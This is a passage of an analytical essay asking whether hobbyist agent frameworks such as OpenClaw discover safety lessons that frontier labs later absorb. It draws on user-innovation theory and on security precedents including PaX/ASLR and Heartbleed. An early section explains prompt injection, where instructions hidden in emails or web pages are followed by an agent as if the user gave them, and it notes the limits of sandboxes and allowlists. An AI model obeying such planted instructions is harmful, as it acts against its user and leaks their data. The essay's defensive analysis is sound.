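# Do open hobbyist agent projects produce safety knowledge that frontier AI labs later absorb?

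## What user-innovation theory predicts about safety

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called an agent framework or harness, that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, browsing the web or sending email. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs, and they build their own agents. Since 2023, individuals outside the labs have also written agent frameworks and published the source code online, free for anyone to run and change. OpenClaw is the main current example.

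Hobbyist agent projects tend to give the agent wide access and few limits. Users report failures on public web pages, where volunteers debate the repairs and any lab can read the discussion. Whether hobbyists find the dangers of agents sooner than labs do, and whether labs then learn from them, are empirical questions, but user-innovation theory gives some reason to expect one answer over another. Eric von Hippel of the MIT Sloan School of Management has spent decades studying where new products come from, and has found that users often invent them before manufacturers do. Nearly all of this research concerns usefulness, though, and safety differs because the person who pays for it is often not the person it protects.

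### How an agent works and why it is risky

A language model by itself only produces text. The framework turns some of that text into action, in a loop:

1. The framework sends the model the user's request, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands).
2. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives the inputs for it.
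3. If the reply is a tool call, the framework runs the tool.
4. The framework adds the result, for instance the contents of a file or a web page, to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the framework reaches a limit on steps or spending. Finding a plumber's invoice in an inbox and filing it might take a dozen rounds. The model acts only through the framework, which is ordinary code and can refuse a tool call or ask the user first.

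The weak point is step 4. An email or web page reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, and models can't reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, which the model then follows as if the user had given them. An attacker can sometimes do this just by sending an email, without breaking into anything.

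The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read a calendar can at worst give its owner the wrong appointments, but one with a shell, saved passwords and an email account can do nearly anything its owner could do at the keyboard. That access is dangerous even without an attacker, because a model that misunderstands a request to tidy one folder may delete another.

Containment techniques limit what an agent can reach or do, regardless of the model's output. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, network and credentials, so a bad command can damage only what is inside. An allowlist names the permitted senders, commands or tools, and the framework blocks everything else. Neither gives complete protection. If the sandbox holds the key to the email account, a hijacked agent can still send mail, and an allowlist of senders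 doesn't stop a hostile message forwarded by a trusted sender. Both also make the agent less useful, which gives people a reason to switch them off.

### Why users come first

Von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) has a chapter on lead users, people who have a need before the wider market does and who benefit personally from solving it. A programmer who wants an assistant with free access to every inbox and folder, at a time when no company sells one, is a lead user. *Free Innovation* (von Hippel, 2017) explains that manufacturers come later because a firm that has to sell many copies waits until it knows how many people want the product. Lead users can start before demand is known because they are building for their own use.

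The other reason is that information can be expensive to move. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer in a form that people elsewhere can use. Some know-how is sticky because its owners cannot put it into words, and some because there is so much of it and nobody can tell beforehand which part will matter. A scientist interviewed about copying a gravity-wave detector worried that the original builder might forget to mention that a technician always weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal. The economist David Teece examined 26 international technology transfers and found that moving the know-how took 19 percent of project costs on average, and 59 percent in one case. When information is this expensive to move, problem solving tends to move to where the information already is.

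*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995), for example, traced the early failures of two machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own circuit-board factories. One inspected dots of solder paste and the other placed components on the boards. Users met 27 problems serious enough to repair. Of these, 22 surprised both users and designers, and factory staff noticed all 22 first. The placing machine, for instance, sometimes failed on light yellow boards. Its designers had worked from samples sent by the factory, which happened to be green. The factory staff knew that board colors varied but did not know that this mattered to the designers.

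In 15 of the 22 surprises, the information that could have prevented the problem already existed during the design work. The designers had that information in 10 of those 15 but could not see that it mattered. The other seven problems arose from later changes, five made by the machines' users and two by people working on other parts of the production process.

A lab that tests an agent on sample inboxes is in much the same position as the designers with their green boards. The things that make the agent fail, such as an old mail server, a shared family computer or a half-finished script, are in users' homes and keep changing.

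*Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) describes how innovating users often show their work openly to rival users and to manufacturers. Without this openness, the labs could make little use of that work. Publishing an innovation without charging for it or restricting its use is called free revealing. Free innovation is narrower, covering only what people develop at their own cost, in unpaid time, and leave unprotected for others to copy. Von Hippel reports that in surveys of six countries, more than 90 percent of the people who had developed products for their own use met both conditions. Their rewards are using the product, the fun of making it, and sometimes the satisfaction of helping others.

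With software, the published design can be the working product. A lab can therefore copy a hobbyist's fix with almost no effort, even where the experience that led to the fix would have been very hard to reproduce.

### A measured case: whitewater kayaking

What users contribute and what it costs them are hard to measure because users keep no accounts. Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen (2011), in *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency*, tried to measure both for whitewater kayaking, whose history is unusually well documented. They searched magazines going back to 1955 and listed 128 equipment innovations that writers had described as interesting, important or significant. They then removed the purely decorative ones. Four experts (a historian of the sport, a filmmaker who had documented it, and two former champions who had founded boat companies) cut and added entries,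 which left 108.

Users had developed 94 of the 108, or 87 percent. Incorporated firms had developed the other 14.

| Period | Important innovations by users | Important innovations by firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1973 | 50 | 0 |
| 1974–2000 | 30 | 10 |
| 1980–1990, "squirt boats" (a low-buoyancy branch of the sport) | 14 | 0 |
| 2000–2010 | 0 | 4 |

To estimate costs, Hienerth and colleagues asked 201 kayakers who had designed and built their own equipment how much time and money they spent on it per year. They valued the time at the US minimum wage and multiplied by the estimated number of innovating kayakers. Managers and historians supplied the figures for firms. In 2012 dollars, users spent about $367 million over 55 years and firms about $84 million. Including all failed attempts, users spent $3.9 million per important innovation and firms spent $6.1 million.

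The researchers then added 25 percent to the firms' costs for overheads such as rent and management. They also subtracted 35 percent from the users' costs, because users attributed about that share of their motivation to enjoyment, learning and helping others, and so had in a sense already received something for their money. The adjusted costs were $2.4 million for users and $7.6 million for firms, hence the paper's main finding that users were about three times as efficient.

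That ratio depends substantially on the adjustments. From 1974 to 2000, the only phase when both groups produced important innovations, the unadjusted costs were about equal. Users were also alone in the early years, when easy inventions were still available, and the researchers acknowledge this bias. The count of who invented what is more reliable than the cost comparison. So is the pattern over time, in which users start alone, firms join once a market exists, and users eventually stop producing important innovations. In the last period, users spent about $60 million without producing any innovation that the experts thought important.

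Much of what the kayakers invented was safety equipment, including a crash helmet, a rescue handle, life jackets made for whitewater, and a ripper that opens the spray cover so that a paddler can get out in an emergency. Kayakers also began carrying a rope to tow one another out of trouble. Because a rope between two boats can itself be dangerous, they later added a quick-release mechanism. Users do, then, invent safety measures, including some that protect other people. But in this case the other people were fellow paddlers on the same river, any of whom might be the next to use the rope.

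### What a lab has to know already

Firms do not always learn from what others publish. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognize the value of an outside idea, take it in and use it commercially. They call this ability absorptive capacity. They draw partly on psychology research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. This implies that a firm's research both generates new knowledge and equips its staff to understand what others have found.

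Firms often rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. This works only if the colleagues have enough background to understand the explanation. Hiring an outside expert has limited benefit because newcomers need time to learn the firm's own routines and problems. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may come to know too little to notice what it is missing, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. When a company rejects anything "not invented here", the cause may sometimes be lockout rather than pride.

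Frontier labs employ security specialists and know their own models in detail, so by this account they should be good at absorbing lessons about agents. They could still miss a lesson that looks unimportant, such as one complaint among thousands in a hobby project's bug reports.

### What to expect from agents

Applied to agents, the theory predicts that hobbyists will run into new failure modes (repeatable ways an agent does harm or an outsider can make it do harm) before the labs do, especially when the failures depend on broad permissions and unusual combinations of tools. It also predicts that hobbyists will publish much of what they find. Their lead would be largest while agents are new and would shrink once the labs sell similar products. The labs would adopt fixes soonest for problems their staff are already working on.

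Lab employees use agents too. An engineer who works all day with the company's own coding agent is a user in von Hippel's sense, and can easily report failures to the colleagues who develop it. The more a lab relies on its own agents, the less reason there is to expect outsiders to discover failures first.

The theory gives much less reason to expect safety fixes when an agent harms other people. A hobbyist whose agent deletes a folder or runs up a large bill has a strong reason to fix the problem. If the agent instead harasses a stranger or leaks a correspondent's private letters, the result is externalized harm, which falls on people who neither build the agent nor choose to run it. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, repeats the economist Hal Varian's illustration that computer owners might happily spend $100 to protect themselves from attack, but would hardly spend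 $1 to stop their machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

Those figures are only illustrative, but Anderson also has evidence from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) conclude more generally that systems tend to fail when the people defending them don't bear all the losses from failure.

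Labs face the same temptation, but they have customers and a reputation to lose, which a volunteer may not. Von Hippel accepts in *Free Innovation* that people have no right to innovate in ways that are unreasonably dangerous to others. He also points out that US federal agencies can regulate only commerce, which leaves noncommercial projects largely outside their authority.

Even fixes that help the user may spread poorly. Someone whose buggy code is good enough for personal use gains little by improving it for strangers, and von Hippel considers this a built-in defect of free innovation. In Finland, among inventors who thought their design would be valuable to many people, only 23 percent had shown it to even one peer, and 19 percent to a firm. Von Hippel expects that, as a result, people without technical skills will not adopt the innovation at all. With agents the result could be worse,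 because a beginner may well install the framework and never reach the sandbox instructions.

Learning through use also requires failures that users notice. In the factories that von Hippel and Tyre studied, a machine stopped or performed badly and somebody complained. But a successful prompt injection may send a private file to a stranger and leave the agent working normally, so the user doesn't notice anything to report. People who look for such silent failures, whether at a lab, at a university or on their own, are more likely to find them.

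Attackers can also read whatever hobbyists publish. An inventor's hull design is no worse for them when a rival copies it, but a published flaw helps attackers until users install the fix. Hienerth and colleagues quote the programmer Eric Raymond's argument that more users find more bugs because each user strains the program in a different way. That is probably right but not very reassuring. Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, an attacker who can search for a thousand hours a year, and a defender with ten thousand times as many hours. The attacker finds one bug in the first year, which the defender will most likely have missed.

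### How to tell whether a lab learned

Three dates matter for each failure or fix: when someone discovered it, when someone published it, and when a lab adopted the lesson in a product or in its own design rules. These do not always come in that order. A lab may know of a failure for a year, fix it quietly, and publish last or never, whereas a hobbyist's bug report is publicly dated. Public records therefore tend to overstate how often hobbyists were first, and the lack of an early document from a lab is only weak evidence that the lab did not know.

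Absorption means that a lab adopts a lesson from outside. If the lesson was published before the lab adopted it, the lab could have learned it from that publication, but showing that it did requires some link between the two. Evidence about absorption falls into four grades, the last of which counts against it. The examples here are invented.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credited | The lab names its outside source | Release notes thank a hobbyist project for a new permission check |
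| Carried by people or code | A person or a piece of software moved from the project to the lab | A lab hires a project's maintainer, who builds the same check there |
| Similar only | The lab's measure came later and resembles the project's, with no known link | Both use an allowlist of commands, the lab six months after the project |
| Independent | Dated records show that the lab had the measure first or reached it by another route | A lab's paper describes its sandbox before the project exists |

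Kayakers themselves brought much of their knowledge into the boat industry. Skilled kayakers founded most of the boat firms, and Hollowform, the first company to make whitewater boats from tough polyethylene, used designs that kayakers had developed. This overlap also makes it harder to count who invented what. Corran Addison was a champion paddler, but his 1995 hull designs count as firm innovations because he was working as a designer for a boat company. The same difficulty arises whenever a hobbyist developer takes a job at a lab.

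Similarity between a lab's safeguard and a hobbyist's is poor evidence by itself that the lab learned from the hobbyist. Cohen and Levinthal argue that absorbing knowledge and creating it are very similar abilities that rest on the same prior knowledge. A lab that knows enough to appreciate a hobbyist's sandbox therefore knows enough to think of one itself. Both may also have drawn on a common source, since sandboxes and allowlists are decades older than language-model agents and any security engineer knows them.

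Probability makes the point more exactly. The weight of a resemblance is the ratio

P(resemblance, if the lab learned from the project) ÷ P(resemblance, if it did not).

A lab would almost certainly adopt an obvious precaution, such as asking the user before deleting files, whether it had learned from the project or worked alone. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and the resemblance is no evidence either way. A shared peculiarity, such as the same odd name for a setting or the same mistake, is better evidence. If a lab that had learned from the project would show the peculiarity half the time, and a lab working alone only one time in a hundred, then finding it multiplies the odds that the lab learned from the project by 50.

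## PaX and OpenSSL: two precedents from open-source security

Programmers have argued since the 1990s about whether publishing source code makes software safer. The argument tends to combine two questions: whether volunteers invent protections that large vendors later adopt, and whether people find flaws sooner in code that anyone can read. One determined programmer can invent a protection, but finding flaws takes many hours of tedious reading. PaX, a set of security changes to the Linux operating system that volunteers began publishing in 2000, is an example of invention. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, shows that flaws can go unnoticed in public code when hardly anyone reads it.

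### How PaX limits an attack

A running program keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory. If it copies incoming data into a space without checking that the data fits, the excess overwrites the memory next to it. This mistake, called a buffer overflow, can let an attacker control what the program does next.

PaX's main design document, dated 2003, gives the project's aim as "prevention and containment of exploit techniques" and leaves finding and fixing such bugs to others. PaX is therefore a containment technique, like an agent's sandbox. The document lists three things an attacker might do after taking control: introduce and run new code, run the program's existing code in a different order, or keep the normal order but supply false data.

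Non-executable memory deals with new code:

1. The operating system divides memory into small blocks, called pages, and records what the program may do with each one.
2. PaX lets a page be writable or executable, but never both. Anything that arrives from outside, such as a network message, lands on a writable page.
3. If the hijacked program tries to run instructions from that page, the system stops the program.
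4. PaX also refuses later requests to make a writable page executable.

Most PC processors in 2000 could not mark individual memory pages as non-executable, so PaX imitated this with other processor features, which slowed programs somewhat. PaX also broke legitimate programs that generate code while they run. Users could exempt these programs one at a time with a tool called chpax.

An attacker can get around non-executable memory by reusing code that is already in memory, such as the standard functions that nearly every program loads. Alexander Peslyak, who had written an earlier Linux patch that made part of memory non-executable, published an attack of this kind in 1997. The attacker has to know where that code is, but on most computers at the time it was always in the same place.

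PaX responded with address space layout randomization (ASLR). Each time a program starts, the operating system loads its main parts at random memory addresses. The attacker then has to guess those addresses, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program.

Suppose the system picks the position with three random bits, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible positions. If the position stays the same between attempts, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs 4.5 guesses on average. If the system picks a new position after every crash, wrong guesses rule nothing out and the average rises to 8. Each extra bit doubles the number of positions.

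| Random bits | Possible positions | Average guesses if the layout stays fixed | Average guesses if the layout changes each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | about 128 | 256 |
| 16 (PaX, shared libraries) | 65,536 | about 33,000 | about 66,000 |
| 24 (PaX, the stack) | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 16.8 million |
| 40 (libraries and stack together) | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion |

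The PaX figures are for the 32-bit PCs of the period. The last row applies when an attack needs both addresses at once, because the bits then add up. In general, with N random bits, the chance of success within x guesses is

x ÷ 2^N if the layout stays fixed, and 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x if it changes each time.

With 16 bits and 16,384 guesses, these come to 25 and 22 percent.

The PaX document on randomization that gives these formulas also describes what weakens the protection. An attacker who can fill a large stretch of memory with copies of the same data doesn't need to guess as precisely. If another bug reveals the program's addresses, the attacker doesn't need to guess at all. Some network servers handle each connection by making a copy of themselves with the same memory layout, so the attacker gets the easier case, where the layout stays fixed between guesses.

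In *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues attacked a web server of that kind, Apache, on a 32-bit machine protected by PaX. Breaking in took 216 seconds on average. They also found that changing the layout more often adds at most one bit of security. This matches the table, where the last column is never more than double the one before it. They concluded that on 32-bit machines randomization would only slow the spread of worms a little.

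That verdict depends on the server restarting after tens of thousands of crashes. The PaX documents recommend a monitor that blocks a program after a few crashes, though PaX itself did not include one. If a monitor allowed ten crashes, the attacker's chance of success would be 10 in 65,536, or about 0.015 percent. Larger addresses also helped. HardenedBSD's *ASLR(4)* (2016), a manual page for a security-focused variant of the FreeBSD operating system, lists a default of 14 random bits for one memory region on 32-bit systems and 42 on 64-bit systems. At the speed of the Apache attack, about 150 guesses a second, guessing 42 bits would take more than 450 years on average.

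The PaX author's broader complaint was that people judged each protection in isolation. Critics dismissed non-executable memory because attackers could reuse existing code. They could equally have dismissed a defense against reuse because attackers could bring in new code. Each objection is correct about a single protection, but neither holds when a system has both. Anyone who evaluates an agent's sandbox and its allowlist separately could make the same mistake.

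### Who adopted the protections

PaX had non-executable memory in 2000 and published the first design and implementation of ASLR, a name it coined, in July 2001. Within about seven years, all the main operating systems had some version of both protections.

| System | Non-executable memory | Address randomization | Evidence of descent from PaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 2003 | 2003 | Similar only |
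| Mainline Linux | 2004 | 2005 | Similar only; credited for other protections from 2016 |
| Windows | 2004 (XP Service Pack 2) | 2007 (Vista) | Similar only, but with PaX's name for randomization |
| macOS | 2006 | 2007 for libraries, 2011 for whole programs | Similar only, but with PaX's name for randomization |

PaX offered non-executable memory before Microsoft and Apple did, but this is only weak evidence that it influenced them. The Burroughs 5000, a computer introduced in 1961, already kept programs from running data as code, and Peslyak's patch also predated PaX. AMD began selling PC processors with a no-execute setting in 2003 and Intel followed, so Microsoft and Apple could have turned it on without a volunteer's example.

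OpenBSD, an operating system developed by volunteers and known for its attention to security, called its version W^X, meaning that memory can be writable or executable but not both. Its 2003 release notes describe the rule without mentioning PaX. Supporters of PaX have complained that OpenBSD took the idea without credit. The dates are consistent with that, but OpenBSD's technique on ordinary PCs differed from PaX's, and anyone could have drawn on the older precedents.

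Randomization is easier to trace because its name is distinctive. Researchers in the early 2000s also used the terms "address obfuscation" and "address-space randomization", but Microsoft and Apple both used the exact phrase that PaX had coined, "address space layout randomization". So the concept very probably reached them from PaX, perhaps through academic papers that had tested it. Windows Vista's design, however, differed from PaX's. It chose among only 256 positions for programs and libraries, and it randomized a program only if the developer had opted in.

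HardenedBSD credits PaX most clearly. Its manual cites the PaX document, and its settings have "pax" in their names. But HardenedBSD is itself a volunteer project, so it had less to lose than any other adopter by acknowledging a source.

### Mainline Linux and the cost of compatibility

Linux is the most revealing case, since PaX was written for it and anyone could have merged the code. Instead, the kernel, the core of the operating system, got its first randomization in 2005 from work connected with Exec Shield, a project Red Hat had started in late 2002. On 32-bit PCs it gave shared libraries 8 random bits, so an attacker had 256 positions to try. PaX gave them 16 bits, or 65,536 positions.

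Kernel developers were still discussing a wider range ten years later. In December 2015, MattJD (2015), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, replied to Brad Spengler in *Increasing the range of address-space layout randomization*. Spengler maintained grsecurity, a collection of security patches that included PaX. MattJD had found the PaX document with a quick web search and gathered that PaX improved on the kernel's version. The information had been public and easy to find for over a decade, so the delay must have had another cause.

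Much of the explanation is a disagreement about whether security patches may break working programs. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, insists that an update must not break programs that worked before. The PaX author accepted breakage, writing that until developers rewrote the affected programs "this is the best we can do". Torvalds wrote in 2017 that the grsecurity developers didn't care what they broke, and called their patches garbage. PaX also came as one large patch, while kernel maintainers want small changes that they can review separately, and its author had little interest in splitting it up.

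In 2015 Kees Cook, a Google employee, started a project to bring protections of this kind into the mainline kernel. One of the first results, in 2016, checks the size of data that the kernel copies to and from ordinary programs. According to the notes accompanying the code, it is based on work by the PaX Team and Spengler. This is credited adoption through code, carried out by an employee of a large vendor.

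Spengler complained that the people copying the work misunderstood parts of it and gave too little credit. Grsecurity had by then restricted its stable patches to paying customers, after a dispute over companies that used its work and its name. In 2017 it stopped publishing its test patches too, ending about 17 years of free revealing. Volunteers may stop sharing their work if a vendor takes it without helping them.

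### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a German graduate student working on it as a volunteer made a mistake in a 2011 update, and a British consultant approved it. The mistake was in a feature that let one computer check its connection to another by sending a short message and requesting it back. The code did not check the message length that the sender gave. If the sender overstated the length, the reply could include other data from nearby in the server's memory, such as passwords or the private keys that protect a site's traffic.

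The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and the flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public on April 7, 2014. Anyone could have read the mistake in the published code during those two years. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw around March 21 and reported it to OpenSSL on April 1. Researchers at Codenomicon, a security company, found it independently two days later. The Finnish cybersecurity authority began contacting software vendors, but the details became public before it had finished. On April 8, participants in a mailing list archived by Openwall (2014) were still trying to work out who had found what and when.

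Two discoveries within two weeks, after two years without any, may have a common cause. Apple and the developers of GnuTLS, another free encryption library, had just fixed serious flaws in their own code, and specialists were paying unusual attention to encryption software that spring. In an interview reproduced in Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), Mehta described his work as a "laborious" review of the source code. He could do this from outside the project because the code was public. But Mehta was a paid specialist, and the other discovery came from a security firm.

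Raymond argued that more users find more bugs, an idea best known by the slogan that with enough eyes, all bugs are shallow. Thousands of large companies relied on OpenSSL without reviewing its code, and very few people did review it. Walden reports that before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. The project had no full-time developers, no policy for handling security flaws, and almost 1,500 open issues. The code was also hard to read, which kept new volunteers away.

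Soon after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with contributions from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The OpenSSL team met in person for the first time in late 2014, wrote the policies it had lacked, and started large-scale changes to the code in February 2015. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled.

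People reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in all the years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The earlier count was lower mainly because few people had been looking. Walden does not conclude that the software got worse, since the code became simpler and better tested over the same period. The study covers one project and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the money from that of worldwide attention. It does give a reason to distrust any project, open or closed, that offers a short list of known flaws as proof of safety.

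Google also made its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, for Android and Chrome, and OpenBSD made another called LibreSSL. The open license let both groups repair the code without waiting for the original team.

OpenSSL was extremely neglected, but two years is not an unusually long time for a vulnerability to go undetected. *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020) cites research by GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, which found that vulnerabilities go undetected for four years on average.

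### Why openness might make no difference

Publishing source code helps both defenders and attackers find flaws, because reading code is easier than testing a finished program from outside. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, shows that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel exactly.

The argument starts with how testing improves software. Some bugs turn up within minutes and others only after years. Let ε be the rate at which random testing hits a particular bug. The chance that the bug survives t hours of testing is then e^(−εt). Large programs have far more rare bugs than common ones, and Anderson's model takes the number with a rate near ε to be roughly k/ε, where k depends on the quality of the original code. Adding up the contributions of all surviving bugs gives the rate at which the next failure will occur:

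∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Doubling the hours of testing therefore halves the failure rate. Bugs disappear quickly at first and then very slowly, as engineers observe in practice.

Now close the source code, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Each rate ε turns into ε/λ:

∫ (ε/λ) · (k/ε) · e^(−εt/λ) dε = k/t

The λ cancels out. If hiding the code makes bugs five times harder to find, 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would with the code open. But the attacker also works at one-fifth of the speed, so finding the next bug takes them about 10,000 hours whether the code is open or closed.

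The result depends on a system having many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson offers it as a way to identify what matters when those conditions fail, and doesn't claim that open and closed products are equally safe in practice. Openness makes each hour of review more productive, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does the review. OpenSSL's main problem was a low t, the amount of testing, because hardly anyone was testing it.

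Several of Anderson's other exceptions bear on volunteer projects. Volunteers generally want to fix failures that irritate them, so the dull parts of a program may get less scrutiny than a hostile government would give them. New code has had little testing, so a project that adds features quickly can lose reliability faster than bug fixes restore it. Flaws may also be related, as they were in the cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. These had existed in relative obscurity for some 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had delayed the discoveries, so the banks were still relying on an old design when it failed all at once.

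Firms have weaknesses too. Anderson's team once gave a vendor advance notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

### What the comparisons measured

If people keep finding flaws in old code at the same rate, reviewing it does little good. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* examined vulnerability records for several operating systems and could not rule this out. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested the idea on OpenBSD, chosen because its developers cared about security. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

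The study covered 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one through old versions of the code to find when it first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the version the study started from. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that about two-thirds of all the old flaws had been found by the end. OpenBSD was getting safer, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that were eventually found had survived for at least 2.6 years after the starting version's release.

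Vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could be due to fading interest. The count also ignores severity, so it misses the benefit of protections such as randomized memory layouts, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. None of this evidence compares open-source software with closed-source software.

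Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, does make that comparison, for eight open and nine closed packages in wide use. Schryen took published vulnerabilities from a US government database in January 2009 and searched by hand for the corresponding patches. The median share still unpatched was 17.6 percent for open packages and 30.4 percent for closed ones. The individual packages tell a more complicated story:

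| Type of software | Open package, share unpatched | Closed package, share unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Firefox 2, 20% | Internet Explorer 7, 66% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1, 5% | Outlook Express 6, 65% |
| Web server | Apache 2, 26% | IIS 5, 48% |
| Office programs | OpenOffice 2, 21% | Microsoft Office 2003, 4% |
| Operating system | Debian 3.1, 14% | Mac OS X 10.2, 7% |
| Database | PostgreSQL 8, 12% | Oracle 10g, 13% |

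Six of the nine closed packages came from Microsoft, so one company's priorities strongly affect the difference in medians. Microsoft left many minor flaws in its browser and email program unpatched but patched nearly everything in Office. Apple and Oracle patched most flaws in closed products. Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity either, and concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. The open packages did avoid the worst results, with none leaving half its known flaws unpatched. But there were only eight open packages, all well known, so this may not hold for small projects.

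*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) reached a compatible result with a different approach. It examined the time between a product's release and its first few vulnerability reports, for both open and closed software, and found that factors outside the software, such as how familiar attackers already are with the code, mattered far more than the software's own qualities.

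### After a flaw becomes public

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied how soon and how widely attackers exploit published flaws. He used two years of records from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for known attacks. As LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports, the data covered 400 million alerts at 960 client firms of a security company. Ransbotham classified the affected products by hand as open or closed source. Attempts to exploit flaws in open-source products began about three days sooner than those against closed-source products and spread to about 50 percent more of the firms.

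Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, thought these conclusions went too far. Aitel, who ran a security company, suspected that a single widely attacked flaw in the blogging software WordPress could skew the whole result. Microsoft released patches in monthly bundles, so attackers had reason to build an exploit for only one flaw in each bundle, whereas open projects released fixes one at a time. Intrusion detection records contain little evidence of attacks that nobody yet knows how to recognize. These objections considerably weaken the 50 percent figure, but they do less to weaken the idea that open code gives attackers a head start, since a published fix points to the flaw it corrects.

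Attacks began 21.5 hours after Heartbleed was announced, according to research cited by Dumitraș (2014). Most large sites installed the corrected software promptly, but an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still use it to impersonate the site. Owners therefore also had to replace their certificates, the digital documents used to verify a site's key, and cancel the old ones. Three weeks later, more than 73 percent of vulnerable certificates had not been replaced, and more than 87 percent had not been canceled. The people at risk were largely the sites' visitors, who had not chosen OpenSSL and could not replace the certificates themselves.

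### When openness helped

Openness helped OpenSSL once people were paid to read and work on its code. Google could examine code it did not own, and new developers could later start work without negotiating for access. Openness had produced little in the years when companies assumed somebody else was reading the code. A popular hobbyist agent framework could be in the same position, with many users reporting crashes and almost nobody checking how it stores passwords.

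AI is making it much easier to read code for flaws. In 2026 NHS England, which runs England's health service, removed public access to its code repositories after receiving reports of flaws through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations a powerful model for defensive security work. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, called the decision wrong, and a petition against it gathered 2,000 signatures within days. On Anderson's reasoning, hiding the code would slow outside defenders as well as attackers. It could still give the owner more time if a model finds flaws faster than the owner can repair them. Repairs also need skilled people, and in 2026 maintainers were already handling large numbers of weak reports.

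Openness also works better when fixes reach users quickly. Publishing a fix may make an abandoned installation less safe, because it shows attackers the flaw and nobody installs the update. A company that runs software on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, but a hobbyist project relies on thousands of separate owners, some of whom will have forgotten that the program is running.

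Before volunteers' protections could reach ordinary users, a vendor also needed a reason to accept the drawbacks. Microsoft had one by 2004. A lecture at UT Austin describes how the Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers in January 2003 by relying on identical code on every machine, a uniformity that randomization removes. Another worm, Blaster, spread among ordinary Windows PCs that August, and new processors were making it possible to block code execution in parts of memory with little slowdown. Linux's leaders felt less pressure and worried more about broken programs, so for years they shipped a much weaker form of randomization than volunteers had already published for Linux.

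## The patient-built artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes have written software that adjusts their insulin day and night. Unlike PaX and OpenSSL, this software makes decisions for its users, which makes it the closest precedent for a machine that acts on its own. The main examples, OpenAPS and Loop, both date from 2015.

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas produces little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar). Patients have to supply it themselves, and too much can kill them. *Transformations in Diabetes Care* describes two devices that help. A continuous glucose monitor takes readings from a small sensor under the skin. An insulin pump delivers a steady background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, mainly for meals. Without software to connect the two devices, a patient still makes dozens of dosing decisions a day.

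### Why patients built it first

The movement began because patients could not easily access their own monitors' readings in real time, according to *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*. Some reverse-engineered the devices and uploaded the data themselves. Others went on to connect the readings to a pump, and they shared their code under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting.

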